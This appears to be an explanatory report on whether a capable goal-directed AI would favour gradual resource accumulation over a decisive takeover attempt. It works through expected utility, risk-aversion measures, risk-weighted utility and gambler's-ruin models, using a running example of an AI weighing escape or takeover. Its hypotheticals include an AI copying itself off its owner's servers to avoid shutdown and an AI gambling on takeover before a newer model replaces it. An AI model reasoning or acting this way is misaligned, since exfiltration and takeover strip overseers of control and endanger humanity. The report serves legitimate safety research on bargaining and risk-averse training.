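# Would a capable goal-directed AI prefer gradual, low-variance power accumulation to decisive action?

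## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI safety researchers expect capable, goal-directed AI systems to seek resources such as money, computing power and influence over people, because these help with almost any goal. A goal-directed system is one that picks its actions for their expected effect on some outcome. This report uses words like "want" and "prefer" to describe that pattern of choice, without implying anything about feelings. A system that wants resources could gain them a little at a time or stake nearly everything on one large move.

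Gradual accumulation means gaining resources or influence in many small steps, none of which risks most of what the agent has. For example, an AI that runs an online shop might be allowed to spend a share of the profit on computing time for its own projects. A bad month costs it a month's profit. Decisive action is one large move that either wins most of what is at stake or loses nearly everything. The same AI would be acting decisively if it copied itself out of its owner's servers and tried, in a single night, to put itself where nobody could switch it off. If it failed, the owner would delete it. A decisive action is a takeover attempt if success would give the AI lasting control over humanity.

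*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses similar words for a different distinction. It contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which strike humanity in one abrupt event, with smaller harms that accumulate until they cross a threshold. Its terms describe how disaster reaches people, whereas the terms in this report describe how an agent chooses to act.

The question matters partly because the answer determines whether people could bargain with such a system. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) describes an AI that has a goal its developers never intended and puts its chance of a successful takeover at 50%. If it cares only about the average amount of resources it ends up with, the attempt is worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer more than that to keep it cooperative, and it might well not believe them. An AI that strongly prefers safe gains would settle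 for very little, around ten cents a day in the paper's main example, as long as it thought it was more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover. Such payments are a form of gradual accumulation, so the bargain works only on an agent with some preference for accumulating power gradually.

The other reason is early warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an older picture in which things go straight from "seems fine" to "we lose". Without claiming that visible failures are likely to come first, the essay treats them as more plausible than that picture allowed, partly because developers replace models often, which could give a model reason to act before it is ready. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that a weak AI might try to take power even when it will probably fail, because the prize is so large. A cautious AI would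 not take that gamble, and a reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this as an objection to making AIs cautious. The reply was that an AI could reveal its unintended goals in exchange for payment, which would alert people without the damage. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one participant also doubts that warning shots would be low-risk, since only an attempt that gets pretty far would persuade governments, and those attempts are the most likely to succeed.

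### Variance, speed and openness

The phrase "gradual, low-variance power accumulation" combines two ideas, speed and variance, and people often add a third, openness. Speed is how soon the agent acts, variance is how widely the possible results differ, and openness is whether anyone can see what the agent is doing. A slow plan can have high variance, as when an AI spends five years preparing for a single attempt, and a fast one can have low variance, as when it buys discounted computing time in an afternoon.

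The computer scientist Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that rational systems will want to acquire resources quickly, so that they can use them for longer and get them before competitors do. This is a reason to act quickly, but not to ignore a greater chance of loss.

Patience is the easiest of these terms to misread, because a patient agent need not be risk-averse. Suppose an agent can try for 1,000 units of resources now with a 30% chance of success, or next year with a 60% chance, all else equal. An agent that cares only about its average gain will wait, because waiting raises that average from 300 units to 600. A long record of good conduct could therefore come from an agent that is willing to take large risks but is waiting for better odds. A risk-averse agent might also act early if waiting is itself dangerous, a possibility that *Can the AI afford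 to wait?* raises for AIs.

Openness is separate from both. The shop-running AI can spend its allowance in full view or secretly take money from the till. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Opening the wallet was a small step, but it led to the AI's shutdown, so it fails the definition of gradual accumulation given above. A small step is safe only if the AI would survive being discovered. Open cooperation may also be temporary. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns that an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would take "a sinister turn" once it expected to do better otherwise.

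### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

Decision theorists describe such choices as choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A lottery's expected value is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. The variance is the average squared distance between the outcomes and the expected value, weighted the same way. Both results of the coin flip lie $50 from the expected value, so its variance is 2,500, while a sure $50 has a variance of zero.

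An agent need not value the second $50 as much as the first. Its utility over resources, written u(x), measures how good an outcome it expects for its goal from holding an amount x. Expected utility is then the average of u(x) instead of the average of x:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the amount beside it. This is separate from how much the agent values the goal itself. As Thornley and MacAskill point out, an AI could care about nothing except paperclips and still get less and less out of each further dollar. They also grant that real systems can at best approximate the maximising of expected utility, since the exact calculation is generally intractable.

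The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate it for the coin flip, which pays $50 on average. For an agent whose utility function has strongly diminishing returns, they get about $38, so the agent prefers the flip to a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39 to the flip. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if its certainty equivalent is higher.

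Risk aversion is a dislike of spread that leaves the average unchanged. An even chance of 5 or 15 units has the same average as a sure 10, but an agent with diminishing returns loses more from the drop to 5 than it gains from the rise to 15. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) proved that three descriptions of "riskier" are equivalent for lotteries with the same average: adding noise that averages to zero, moving probability from the middle towards both ends, and being worse for every risk-averse agent.

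Ranking by variance is different, as they also showed. Suppose lottery A gives 10 units with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while lottery B gives 8 units with probability 0.95 and 28 otherwise. Both average 9 units, but A has a variance of 9 and B a variance of 19. An agent with no use for more than 8 units should take B, despite its higher variance, because it never gives less than 8. An agent that can use up to 10 units should take A, which gives it 9 usable units on average, against 8.1 from B. Both agents are risk-averse. "Low-variance" is therefore a slightly loose name for what a cautious agent wants, and it can mislead when one lottery has a small chance of disaster.

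### Why agents with different goals would want resources

All of this assumes that the AI wants resources. The idea that most AIs would goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed resource acquisition among the tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show "unless explicitly counteracted". He later gave the example of a robot built only to win chess games. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers or robbing banks would serve its seemingly harmless goal.

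Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to recheck the count, though each check would add less than the one before. Bostrom expects a technologically mature agent to keep expanding despite steeply declining returns, because acquiring more resources would also take less and less effort. For example, one self-reproducing space probe could start the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe.

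That argument explains why an agent would acquire more resources when they are very easy to get. But an agent whose returns decline that steeply has little reason to risk what it already holds, so the paperclip counter could keep accumulating resources without ever gambling them. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology to expand easily and for agents facing rivals of similar power.

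In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue what would be useful to it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the mathematical theorems people cite for AI power-seeking fail to show that an AI would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that it would pursue some power.

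One of Thorstad's targets is a 2021 result by Turner and colleagues. In their model, being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on keeps many states within reach, so staying on is at least as good under most ways of assigning rewards to states. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it cannot return. By the same reasoning, most agents would now head for Dreamland. He argues that if a sophisticated agent would not actually do so, counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour, and if it would, designers have an easy fix. He also objects that the theorems make agents clever enough to overpower humanity yet model them with simple trial-and-reward learning, assume almost nothing about the designers, and leave out moral understanding and motivation.

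This leaves the claim that resources are useful mostly intact, but makes it less certain how hard an agent would pursue them and what it would give up to get them. Both depend in large part on the agent's attitude to risk.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the idea holds up. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. If one position extends that range in every direction compared with another, any expected-utility maximiser with any preferences at all will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Real options seldom differ in this way, though, and his proof that power cannot rank all of them relies on a case that bears directly on risk.

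Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless takes the first option, because it guarantees a perfect outcome and the second gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless takes the second option, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of the perfect outcome instead of 1 in 9. Both agents seek power, but the first wants to avoid the worst outcome and the second wants a better chance of the best one. Knowing only that an AI seeks power is not enough to tell which of these agents it resembles.

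Tarsney finds the convergence idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. He leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences. He notes that answering this question requires well-motivated assumptions about the agent's utility function and the downsides and risks it faces.

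### The worked case

A single invented example makes it possible to compare such assumptions. An agent holds 1 unit of resources and chooses once between two lotteries.

| | Gradual | Decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings after success | 20 units | 1,000 units |
| Probability of success | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Holdings after failure | 0.01 units | 0.01 units |
| Expected value | about 19 units | about 300 units |
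| Variance | about 19 | about 210,000 |

Gradual stands for a whole course of small steps. Its 5% chance of failure covers whatever might end that course, such as a newer model taking the agent's place, and no single step carries all of it. The expected values follow directly:

Gradual: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 19.0005

Decisive: 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 300.007

Decisive yields nearly sixteen times as much as Gradual on average, so a risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent would choose it. An agent would choose Gradual only if it were more than mildly risk-averse, because the safer route means giving up about 281 units of expected value. Later sections apply other criteria to the same two lotteries.

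Decisive would still have the higher average with much worse odds, down to a success probability of about 1.9%, where it equals Gradual. A risk-neutral agent would therefore choose Decisive even with a 98% chance of failure.

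## Diminishing returns and the shape of utility

A risk-neutral agent accepts such poor odds because it values the thousandth unit of resources as much as the first, so its utility function is a straight line. The function is concave, bending downwards, if each further unit adds less utility than the one before, and convex, bending upwards, if each adds more. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, an economics reference page, proves that an agent maximising expected utility is risk-averse if its function is concave and risk-seeking if it is convex. The proof doesn't establish how concave the function must be for an agent to choose Gradual over Decisive, or whether most goals would make it that concave.

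### Measuring the bend

The obvious measure is the second derivative u″, the rate at which the slope changes. But doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing a single choice. In the 1960s the economists John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow solved this by dividing by the slope u′, which doubles too:

absolute risk aversion: A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

relative risk aversion: R(w) = w × A(w)

*Risk Aversion* (Toda, 2017) explains absolute risk aversion, A(w), through the sure amount an agent with wealth w would give up to avoid a small gamble that averages zero. Approximating the utility function near w by its slope and curvature gives an amount of ½ × A(w) × the variance of the gamble. With logarithmic utility, A(w) is 1/w, so an agent with 10 units would give up about 0.05 units to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses 1 unit, and an agent with 100 units would give up about 0.005. The same calculation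 yields relative risk aversion when the gamble and the amount given up are expressed as fractions of wealth.

Two families of utility functions each hold one of these numbers fixed. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) means A(w) = α at every level of wealth, which gives u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), up to a change of scale. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) means R(w) = γ, which gives u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ is 1. Linear utility is the case γ = 0, and square-root utility is γ = ½. According to the university handbook EconPort, a CRRA agent keeps the same percentage of its wealth in risky assets as it gets richer. A CARA agent keeps the same absolute amount in them.

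Toda's formula works only for small gambles, and a takeover attempt is a large one. A theorem of Pratt's, which HET Website also proves, covers gambles of any size. If one agent has higher absolute risk aversion than another at every level of wealth, it will pay at least as much as the other to avoid the same gamble.

### Verdicts on the worked case

Square-root utility is a mild form of risk aversion, and it still chooses Decisive:

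Gradual: 0.95 × √20 + 0.05 × √0.01 = 4.249 + 0.005 ≈ 4.25

Decisive: 0.3 × √1,000 + 0.7 × √0.01 = 9.487 + 0.070 ≈ 9.56

Logarithmic utility (natural logarithms here) reverses the choice:

Gradual: 0.95 × 2.996 + 0.05 × (−4.605) ≈ 2.62

Decisive: 0.3 × 6.908 + 0.7 × (−4.605) ≈ −1.15

The logarithmic agent's certainty equivalent is 13.7 units for Gradual and 0.32 for Decisive. It already holds 1 unit, so it would rather do nothing than try Decisive. If failure under either plan left it with its original 1 unit instead of 0.01, it would still prefer Gradual, with an expected log utility of 2.85 against 2.07 for Decisive.

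The table adds a CARA agent, a convex agent and two agents that care only about reaching a threshold. Expected utilities can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the chance of success at which Decisive and Gradual would be equally good.

| Utility u(w) | Gradual | Decisive | Choice | Break-even chance for Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, w² | 380 | 300,000 | Decisive | 0.04% |
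| Linear, w | 19.0 | 300.0 | Decisive | 1.9% |
| Square root, √w | 4.25 | 9.56 | Decisive | 13% |
| Logarithmic, log w | 2.62 | −1.15 | Gradual | 63% |
| CARA, 1 − e^(−0.1w) | 0.82 | 0.30 | Gradual | 82% |
| 1 if w is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Gradual | 95% |
| 1 if w is at least 500, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Decisive | none: any chance will do |

As risk aversion increases, an agent with CRRA utility switches from preferring Decisive to preferring Gradual at a γ of about 0.73, between square-root utility (γ = 0.5) and logarithmic utility (γ = 1). Leaving out the constant divisor, Decisive has an expected utility of 2.56 at γ = 0.7, compared with 2.35 for Gradual. At γ = 0.75, Gradual is ahead by 2.02 to 1.91. The preference switches only once because Decisive is more likely to end in the worst outcome and is the only option that can reach the best one, so more risk aversion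 always counts against it.

A coefficient of 0.73 is low by human standards. An agent with that coefficient would accept an even chance of losing 10% of its wealth or gaining about 10.8%. Toda thinks most people's coefficients lie between about 2 and 5, and people in that range would want a gain of between 12.5% and 20% to risk the same loss. But an agent with human-like caution would not choose Gradual either. At γ = 2, the certainty equivalent of Gradual is only 0.2 units, because the 5% chance of falling to 0.01 outweighs everything else, so the agent would rather keep the 1 unit it has.

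Unlike logarithmic utility, CARA utility has a ceiling. If the prize for Decisive rises from 1,000 units to a trillion, the CARA agent in the table still values the attempt at 0.30, because 1,000 units already brought it almost to that ceiling. The logarithmic agent would switch to Decisive at a prize of about 280 million units. For prizes as large as a planet or a galaxy, whether utility has a ceiling matters more than how sharply either function bends near the start.

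The ceiling on utility leads the agent to choose Gradual only if Gradual gets it reasonably near that ceiling, which depends on α. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, Gradual's 20 units yield an expected utility of 0.17, and the agent chooses Decisive. Its choice switches at an α of about 0.019. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which recommends CARA as a target for training, gives an example with α at one millionth per dollar. That AI is about indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so anyone testing it with gambles of that size would call it risk-neutral. Yet, whatever the prize, it would refuse any coin flip on which it could lose $700,000.

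### From a goal to a utility over resources

Few goals mention resources at all. An AI that wants paperclips gets its attitude to money from two things: how it values paperclips, and how many of them money will buy. Write V for its utility over paperclips and f(w) for the most paperclips it can make with w units of resources. Then u(w) = V(f(w)), and differentiating twice gives

A(w) = f′(w) × (aversion to risk in paperclips) + (−f″(w) / f′(w))

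The second term depends only on the technology. If V is linear, the first term is zero, but the AI is still risk-averse in resources whenever each further unit of resources makes fewer extra paperclips. Yass gives a general reason to expect such diminishing returns in the LessWrong essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents*. An agent takes the best available opportunities first, and those run out. A paperclip maker uses the richest ore and the cheapest electricity first, then has to use poorer ore and more expensive electricity.

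The AI's choice depends on how quickly its returns diminish. If paperclip output grows with the square root of resources, this AI is the square-root agent in the table and chooses Decisive, but if output grows with the logarithm, it chooses Gradual. Returns could also stop diminishing. An AI confined to one planet might exhaust its good ore quickly, but with access to other galaxies it could make roughly twice as many paperclips from twice as many galaxies. The same AI could therefore be quite risk-averse with its first million dollars and close to risk-neutral about galaxies, which are what it would gain from a takeover.

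Thornley and MacAskill also apply this link between goals and resources in reverse, reasoning from an AI's attitude to resource risk back to its values. Suppose an AI values paperclips linearly, resources convert into paperclips linearly, and it knows this. If training nevertheless makes it consistently risk-averse in resources, training must have changed its values, its beliefs about the conversion, or its habit of choosing what serves its values best. They conjecture that its values would change, because false beliefs or inconsistent choices would hurt its performance in the rest of training.

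A goal can also set the ceiling. If an AI wants only a hundred paperclips, V stops rising at a hundred paperclips, and u stops rising at the amount of resources needed to make them.

### Does caution follow from most goals?

Carl Shulman argued early on that most goals would make an AI cautious in this sense. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), he considers an AI that could plausibly overpower humanity but cannot be confident of it. He argues that Omohundro's drives make such an AI less threatening than an unbeatable one, because its poorer odds also weaken its motive to fight instead of cooperating. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, he then argued more generally that, "save for a narrow class of exceptions", diverse utility functions converge on risk aversion with respect to resources. An AI with this risk aversion would accept a credible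 offer of cooperation unless it thought victory very likely.

Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work she credits mostly to Shulman, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. She considers AIs that each want copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum n that varies between AIs. When n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. When n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance, which yields a hundred billion times as many copies on average.

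In the third case, n is vastly larger than the universe could hold, so the AI's best hope is that unknown physics gives it access to far more resources. Even at a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the chance to make 10²⁰⁰ copies far outweighs anything it could achieve by ordinary means. The AI would therefore spend its resources on physics experiments. Salamon points out that the ability to run experiments does not grow in proportion to the share of the universe one controls, and she thinks this may well leave the AI fairly risk-averse.

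Salamon also appeals to human intuition. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner described a choice between a happy life for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (10¹⁰⁰), and most people apparently choose the happy life. Salamon would not, but she suggests that anyone would refuse the gamble if the chance fell to something like one in 10²⁰. That is probably right, and it shows that people do not value years linearly, but it is little evidence about choices at odds of 30%.

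The convergence claim is convincing for goals that an AI can satisfy with few resources. For other goals, the first problem is that the claim addresses only whether utility is concave, while the choice depends on how concave it is. The square-root agent is risk-averse by every definition, yet it attempts Decisive whenever the chance of success is above 13%, even if victory is far from very likely. So even if nearly all goals produced concave utility, that would not establish that AIs would behave as Shulman hopes.

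Goals that scale with the universe are a further difficulty. They may be more common than Salamon's family of goals suggests, in which n can be any number and only values near the universe's capacity give a straight line. An AI's goals aren't drawn at random from that family, and "as many as possible" is a very simple goal. On her account, an AI with that goal ends up in the third case, where the answer depends entirely on the physics experiments. A commenter on Yass's essay makes nearly the same point about novel physics and guesses that the AI would want perhaps a few galaxies of resources before further research capacity stopped helping. If so, the AI becomes cautious only after it has acquired that much. An AI in a laboratory has far less, and what it could gain by good behaviour might hardly improve its chances.

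Some goals can't be advanced at all without a minimum amount of resources. Suppose an AI cares only about running independently of its owner, and that this takes 500 units of hardware and electricity. Gradual's 20 units are useless to it, so it chooses Decisive at any odds, as in the last row of the table. Once it had 500 units, it would become extremely cautious. Economists have long used utility curves that combine risk-seeking and caution in this way. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that people's utility bends downwards at low incomes, upwards in the middle and downwards again at the top, which would explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. HET Website reports Harry Markowitz's objection that if such a curve were fixed to income levels, the very rich would never accept a fair bet, yet they can be seen gambling in Monte Carlo. He suggested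 attaching the curve to changes from a person's usual income instead. If an AI's curve worked that way, its threshold would rise as it got richer, and it could not pass the threshold for good as it could with a fixed curve.

Contests in which only relative power counts can produce the same effect with no threshold in the goal. Suppose the AI faces a rival with K units and wins everything with probability w/(w + K), its share of the combined resources. That function is concave, so the AI is risk-averse in resources. Against a rival with 10 units it chooses Gradual:

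Gradual: 0.95 × 20/30 ≈ 0.63

Decisive: 0.3 × 1,000/1,010 ≈ 0.30

Against a rival with 100 units it chooses Decisive:

Gradual: 0.95 × 20/120 ≈ 0.16

Decisive: 0.3 × 1,000/1,100 ≈ 0.27

(The failure outcomes add almost nothing to either.) The switch comes when the rival has about 46 units. If the larger side usually wins outright, and a small lead is therefore very valuable, the function turns convex for the weaker side and Decisive becomes more attractive. An AI that saw all of humanity as its rival would be much the weaker side at first, and 20 units would help it little.

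Shulman's claim is therefore strongest for an AI whose goal is modest compared with what people could give it. Thornley and MacAskill propose deliberately training AIs to be risk-averse rather than relying on this claim. They acknowledge that training may push AIs towards ambition, meaning that the AIs place a high value on very large quantities of resources.

### Agents with convex utility

Yass considers an extreme case of the opposite shape, an agent whose utility doubles with every added unit. An AI that has seized control of its own reward could be such an agent if it wants to store the largest possible number, since each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number it can hold. Its Arrow–Pratt absolute risk aversion is constant, as in CARA, but negative, at −0.69. In the worked case it would choose Decisive even if the chance of success were one in 10²⁹⁰.

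In Yass's story, an agent like this has taken over nearly everything except one townhouse, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent's best plan for seizing the house has a one-in-eighty-billion chance of working. The house would add almost nothing to its holdings but would double its utility many times over, so it attacks and loses everything.

Several commenters replied that such agents would rarely be a problem, because they would keep gambling until nearly all of them had lost everything. Yass concedes that the agent in the story would probably not have survived long enough to own most of the universe, but still thinks people should prepare for convex AIs. Yass seems right about early takeover attempts, because if the commenters are right, few convex agents will become rich because they make reckless attempts while they are poor.

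Another commenter suggested that even a convex agent might behave as if resources were bounded. Once it held everything, there would be nobody left to gamble against, and until then it might maximise its chance of reaching that point. It would then act like an agent with a very high threshold, still choosing Decisive in the worked case but waiting if that improved its odds. There was also a dispute about whether repeated betting pushes every rational agent towards concave behaviour, which depends on the argument from long-run growth.

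It might be possible to bargain with a convex agent if the offer is a lottery. One commenter proposed giving the agent in the story slightly better odds of getting the townhouse than an attack would, on condition that it shut down if it lost. The agent would prefer this deal to attacking, but it would be difficult to make it shut down after losing. The same commenter warned against trusting concave agents too much, since an AI that dislikes risk might decide that killing all humans is more reliable than leaving them alive to do something unpredictable.

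Yass is unsure how likely convex utility is in practice. He speculates that developers might increase rewards for late, hard-won improvements to offset diminishing returns, and that this could teach a convex goal. After seeing an example of this practice, Yass thought it unlikely to produce convex utility. Diminishing returns are common in the world and steep increasing returns look rarer, so utility that is convex over a limited range, because of a threshold or a contest, is a more plausible worry than utility that stays convex indefinitely.

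### Caution without diminishing returns

All these agents maximise expected utility, so only the curvature of their utility functions can make them risk-averse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example that curvature doesn't seem to explain, in which two people agree on the values and the odds but choose differently. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes that chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is certain of a seat.

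In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Therefore no utility function, whatever its curvature, can produce both preferences.

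The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a theory that can. It adds a risk function r, which determines how much weight an agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a lottery with two outcomes,

risk-weighted expected utility = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, r(p) = p gives back ordinary expected utility, and an r that lies above p, such as √p, makes an agent risk-seeking. An r below p, such as p², makes it risk-averse. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of that name, stresses that she offers this as a rival account of ideal rationality and not as a description of how people happen to choose.

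In the worked case, the theory lets an agent with linear utility choose Gradual only if its risk function is severe. With r(p) = p², Decisive scores 90 and Gradual 18. Gradual overtakes it at an exponent of about 3.4, and with r(p) = p⁴ it leads by 16.3 to 8.1. The two kinds of caution can also combine to change the choice. An agent with only square-root utility or only r(p) = p² chooses Decisive, but an agent with both chooses Gradual, by 4.05 to 2.94.

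The standard objection is that the extra function is unnecessary because the agent's attitude to risk can be included in the description of the outcomes. On this view, Kate values a secure dinner more than a lucky one, so she and Nate never agreed on the values. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) shows how to redescribe outcomes this way in general. Buchak's formula can be regrouped so that each outcome's utility is multiplied by a factor s, which leaves an ordinary average weighted by probability. With linear utility and r(p) = p⁴, the factor for success in Decisive is r(0.3)/0.3 = 0.027, so 1,000 units won at those odds count as 27. The agent is then maximising expected utility over outcomes such as "1,000 units won on a 30% chance".

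The drawback is that the same 1,000 units now have a different utility in every lottery. If the odds can count as part of an outcome, expected utility theory can fit almost any pattern of choice and so predicts very little. Clatterbuck and colleagues do not favour the approach. However, Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that the curvature of a utility function cannot explain all plausible risk aversion. In Rabin's best-known example, an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

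Thornley and MacAskill regard that kind of behaviour as unwise but harmless in an AI, and they prefer CARA to Buchak's theory partly because an AI should still endorse CARA on reflection. A CARA agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so it isn't vulnerable to the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off for certain. Buchak's agents violate one of those axioms, as the Allais choices do, and a sophisticated AI might see that as a reason to change its preferences.

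The two theories also differ when the prize grows. Risk weighting reduces the value of a large prize by a fixed factor but does not cap it, so the linear agent with r(p) = p⁴, which refuses Decisive at 1,000 units, would accept it at a little over 2,010.

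## Avoiding ruin and reaching a target

The agents so far were cautious or reckless because of how they valued resources or weighed probabilities, but an agent's circumstances can have the same effect. Suppose an agent with linear utility has 1 unit of resources and will earn 1 more in each of the next 50 months, unless it runs out, which would permanently end its income. Someone offers it an even chance of gaining 10 units or losing the 1 it has. The bet alone would gain it 4.5 units on average, but losing would also end its 50 units of future income. That risk lowers the bet's average value by 25 units, so the agent refuses. It would accept if it had fewer than nine months of income ahead.

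Ruin is a loss after which an agent can no longer participate. For example, an AI is ruined if it tries to escape, fails and gets deleted.

### The gambler's ruin

The standard model of ruin is a gambler who makes a series of even-money bets, winning each with probability p and losing it with probability q = 1 − p. The gambler stops on reaching a target of a units or on falling to zero. Let f(x) be the chance of reaching the target from x units when every bet is 1 unit. After one bet the gambler has either x + 1 or x − 1 units, so

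f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1)

with f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1. Writing the left side as p f(x) + q f(x) and rearranging gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each extra unit therefore raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the unit before it. The increases must add up to 1 over all a units, and summing them as a geometric series gives the gambler's ruin formula:

f(x) = [(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^a − 1]

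At p = 0.5 the increases are all equal and f(x) is simply x/a. The same formula covers larger bets, because going from 8 units to 16 in bets of 2 is equivalent to going from 4 to 8 in bets of 1. For a gambler with 8 units and a target of 16, it gives these chances of success:

| Size of each bet | Win chance 0.45 | Win chance 0.5 | Win chance 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 units | 31% | 50% | 69% |
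| 4 units | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 8 units | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The total amount the gambler stakes explains the pattern. At a win chance of 0.45, each unit staked loses a tenth of a unit on average. By a formula in Siegrist's introduction to the subject, *How to Gamble If You Must*, a gambler betting 1 unit at a time makes about 53 bets on average before stopping, and so loses about 5.3 of the original 8 units. The gambler ends with either 16 units or nothing, so the remaining average of 2.7 units means a 17% chance of success. A single bet of 8 units loses 0.8 units on average, which leaves 7.2 and a 45% chance. At 0.55, each unit staked gains a tenth of a unit on average, so many small bets give a better chance of success than a single large one.

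### Bold and timid play

A gambler can also vary the size of its bets. In bold play, it stakes everything it has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy has a better chance of success than bold play when p is at most one half. In timid play, the gambler always makes the smallest bet allowed. Ross (1972) proved in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* that timid play is best when p is at least one half. He also pointed out that each strategy is the worst possible where the other is best, because the gambler's losses are an opponent's winnings.

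Both proofs use the same test. Let V(x) be a strategy's chance of success from x units. The strategy is optimal if, for every x and every permitted bet y,

p V(x + y) + q V(x − y) ≤ V(x)

In other words, the gambler never gains by making one different bet and then going back to the strategy. A series of different bets therefore doesn't help either.

With favourable odds and no minimum bet, the gambler can bring its chance of reaching the target as close to 100% as it likes by making smaller bets. If it has a 55% chance of winning each bet and starts with 8 units, it has a 96% chance of reaching 16 by betting half a unit at a time, and a 99.8% chance by betting a quarter of a unit.

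At bad odds, bold play is one of many optimal strategies, and some of the others look cautious. Siegrist shows how to construct infinitely many. For example, a gambler with 6 units and a target of 16 can play boldly and stake all 6, or can stake only 2 to try to reach 8. If the 2-unit bet fails, the gambler stakes the remaining 4. Once the gambler has 8, they stake everything. With a 0.45 chance of winning each bet, both plans succeed about 31% of the time. Someone who saw only the 2-unit bet could easily think the gambler was careful.

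Like the threshold agents in the earlier table, these gamblers care only about reaching a target, but this goal gives extra units diminishing returns when the odds are good and increasing returns when they are bad. If the gamblers bet one unit at a time with a 55% chance of winning each bet, the first 4 units raise their chance of reaching 16 from zero to 58%, while the last 4 add only 5 percentage points. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, the first 4 units add 5 points and the last 4 add 58.

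An agent has reason to go slowly if its position tends to improve, as when an AI's developers keep giving it more responsibility. It has reason to gamble while it still can if its position is getting worse, as when an AI expects a newer model to replace it. In a related pattern, some game-playing programs play safe when they are ahead. Having a target may itself encourage risk. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that language models went bankrupt more often in gambling tasks when their prompts set a goal.

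In the worked case, an agent that needs 500 units chose Decisive because Gradual's 20 units were useless to it. Gradual could become the better choice if the agent can repeat it. If every success multiplies its holdings by 20, three successes take it from 1 unit to 8,000, and its chance of achieving all three is 86%, compared with 30% for Decisive. But if each success only adds 20 units, the agent needs 25 in a row, which has about a 28% chance, so Decisive is slightly better. An agent with a distant target will prefer gradual accumulation only if its small gains compound or carry very little risk.

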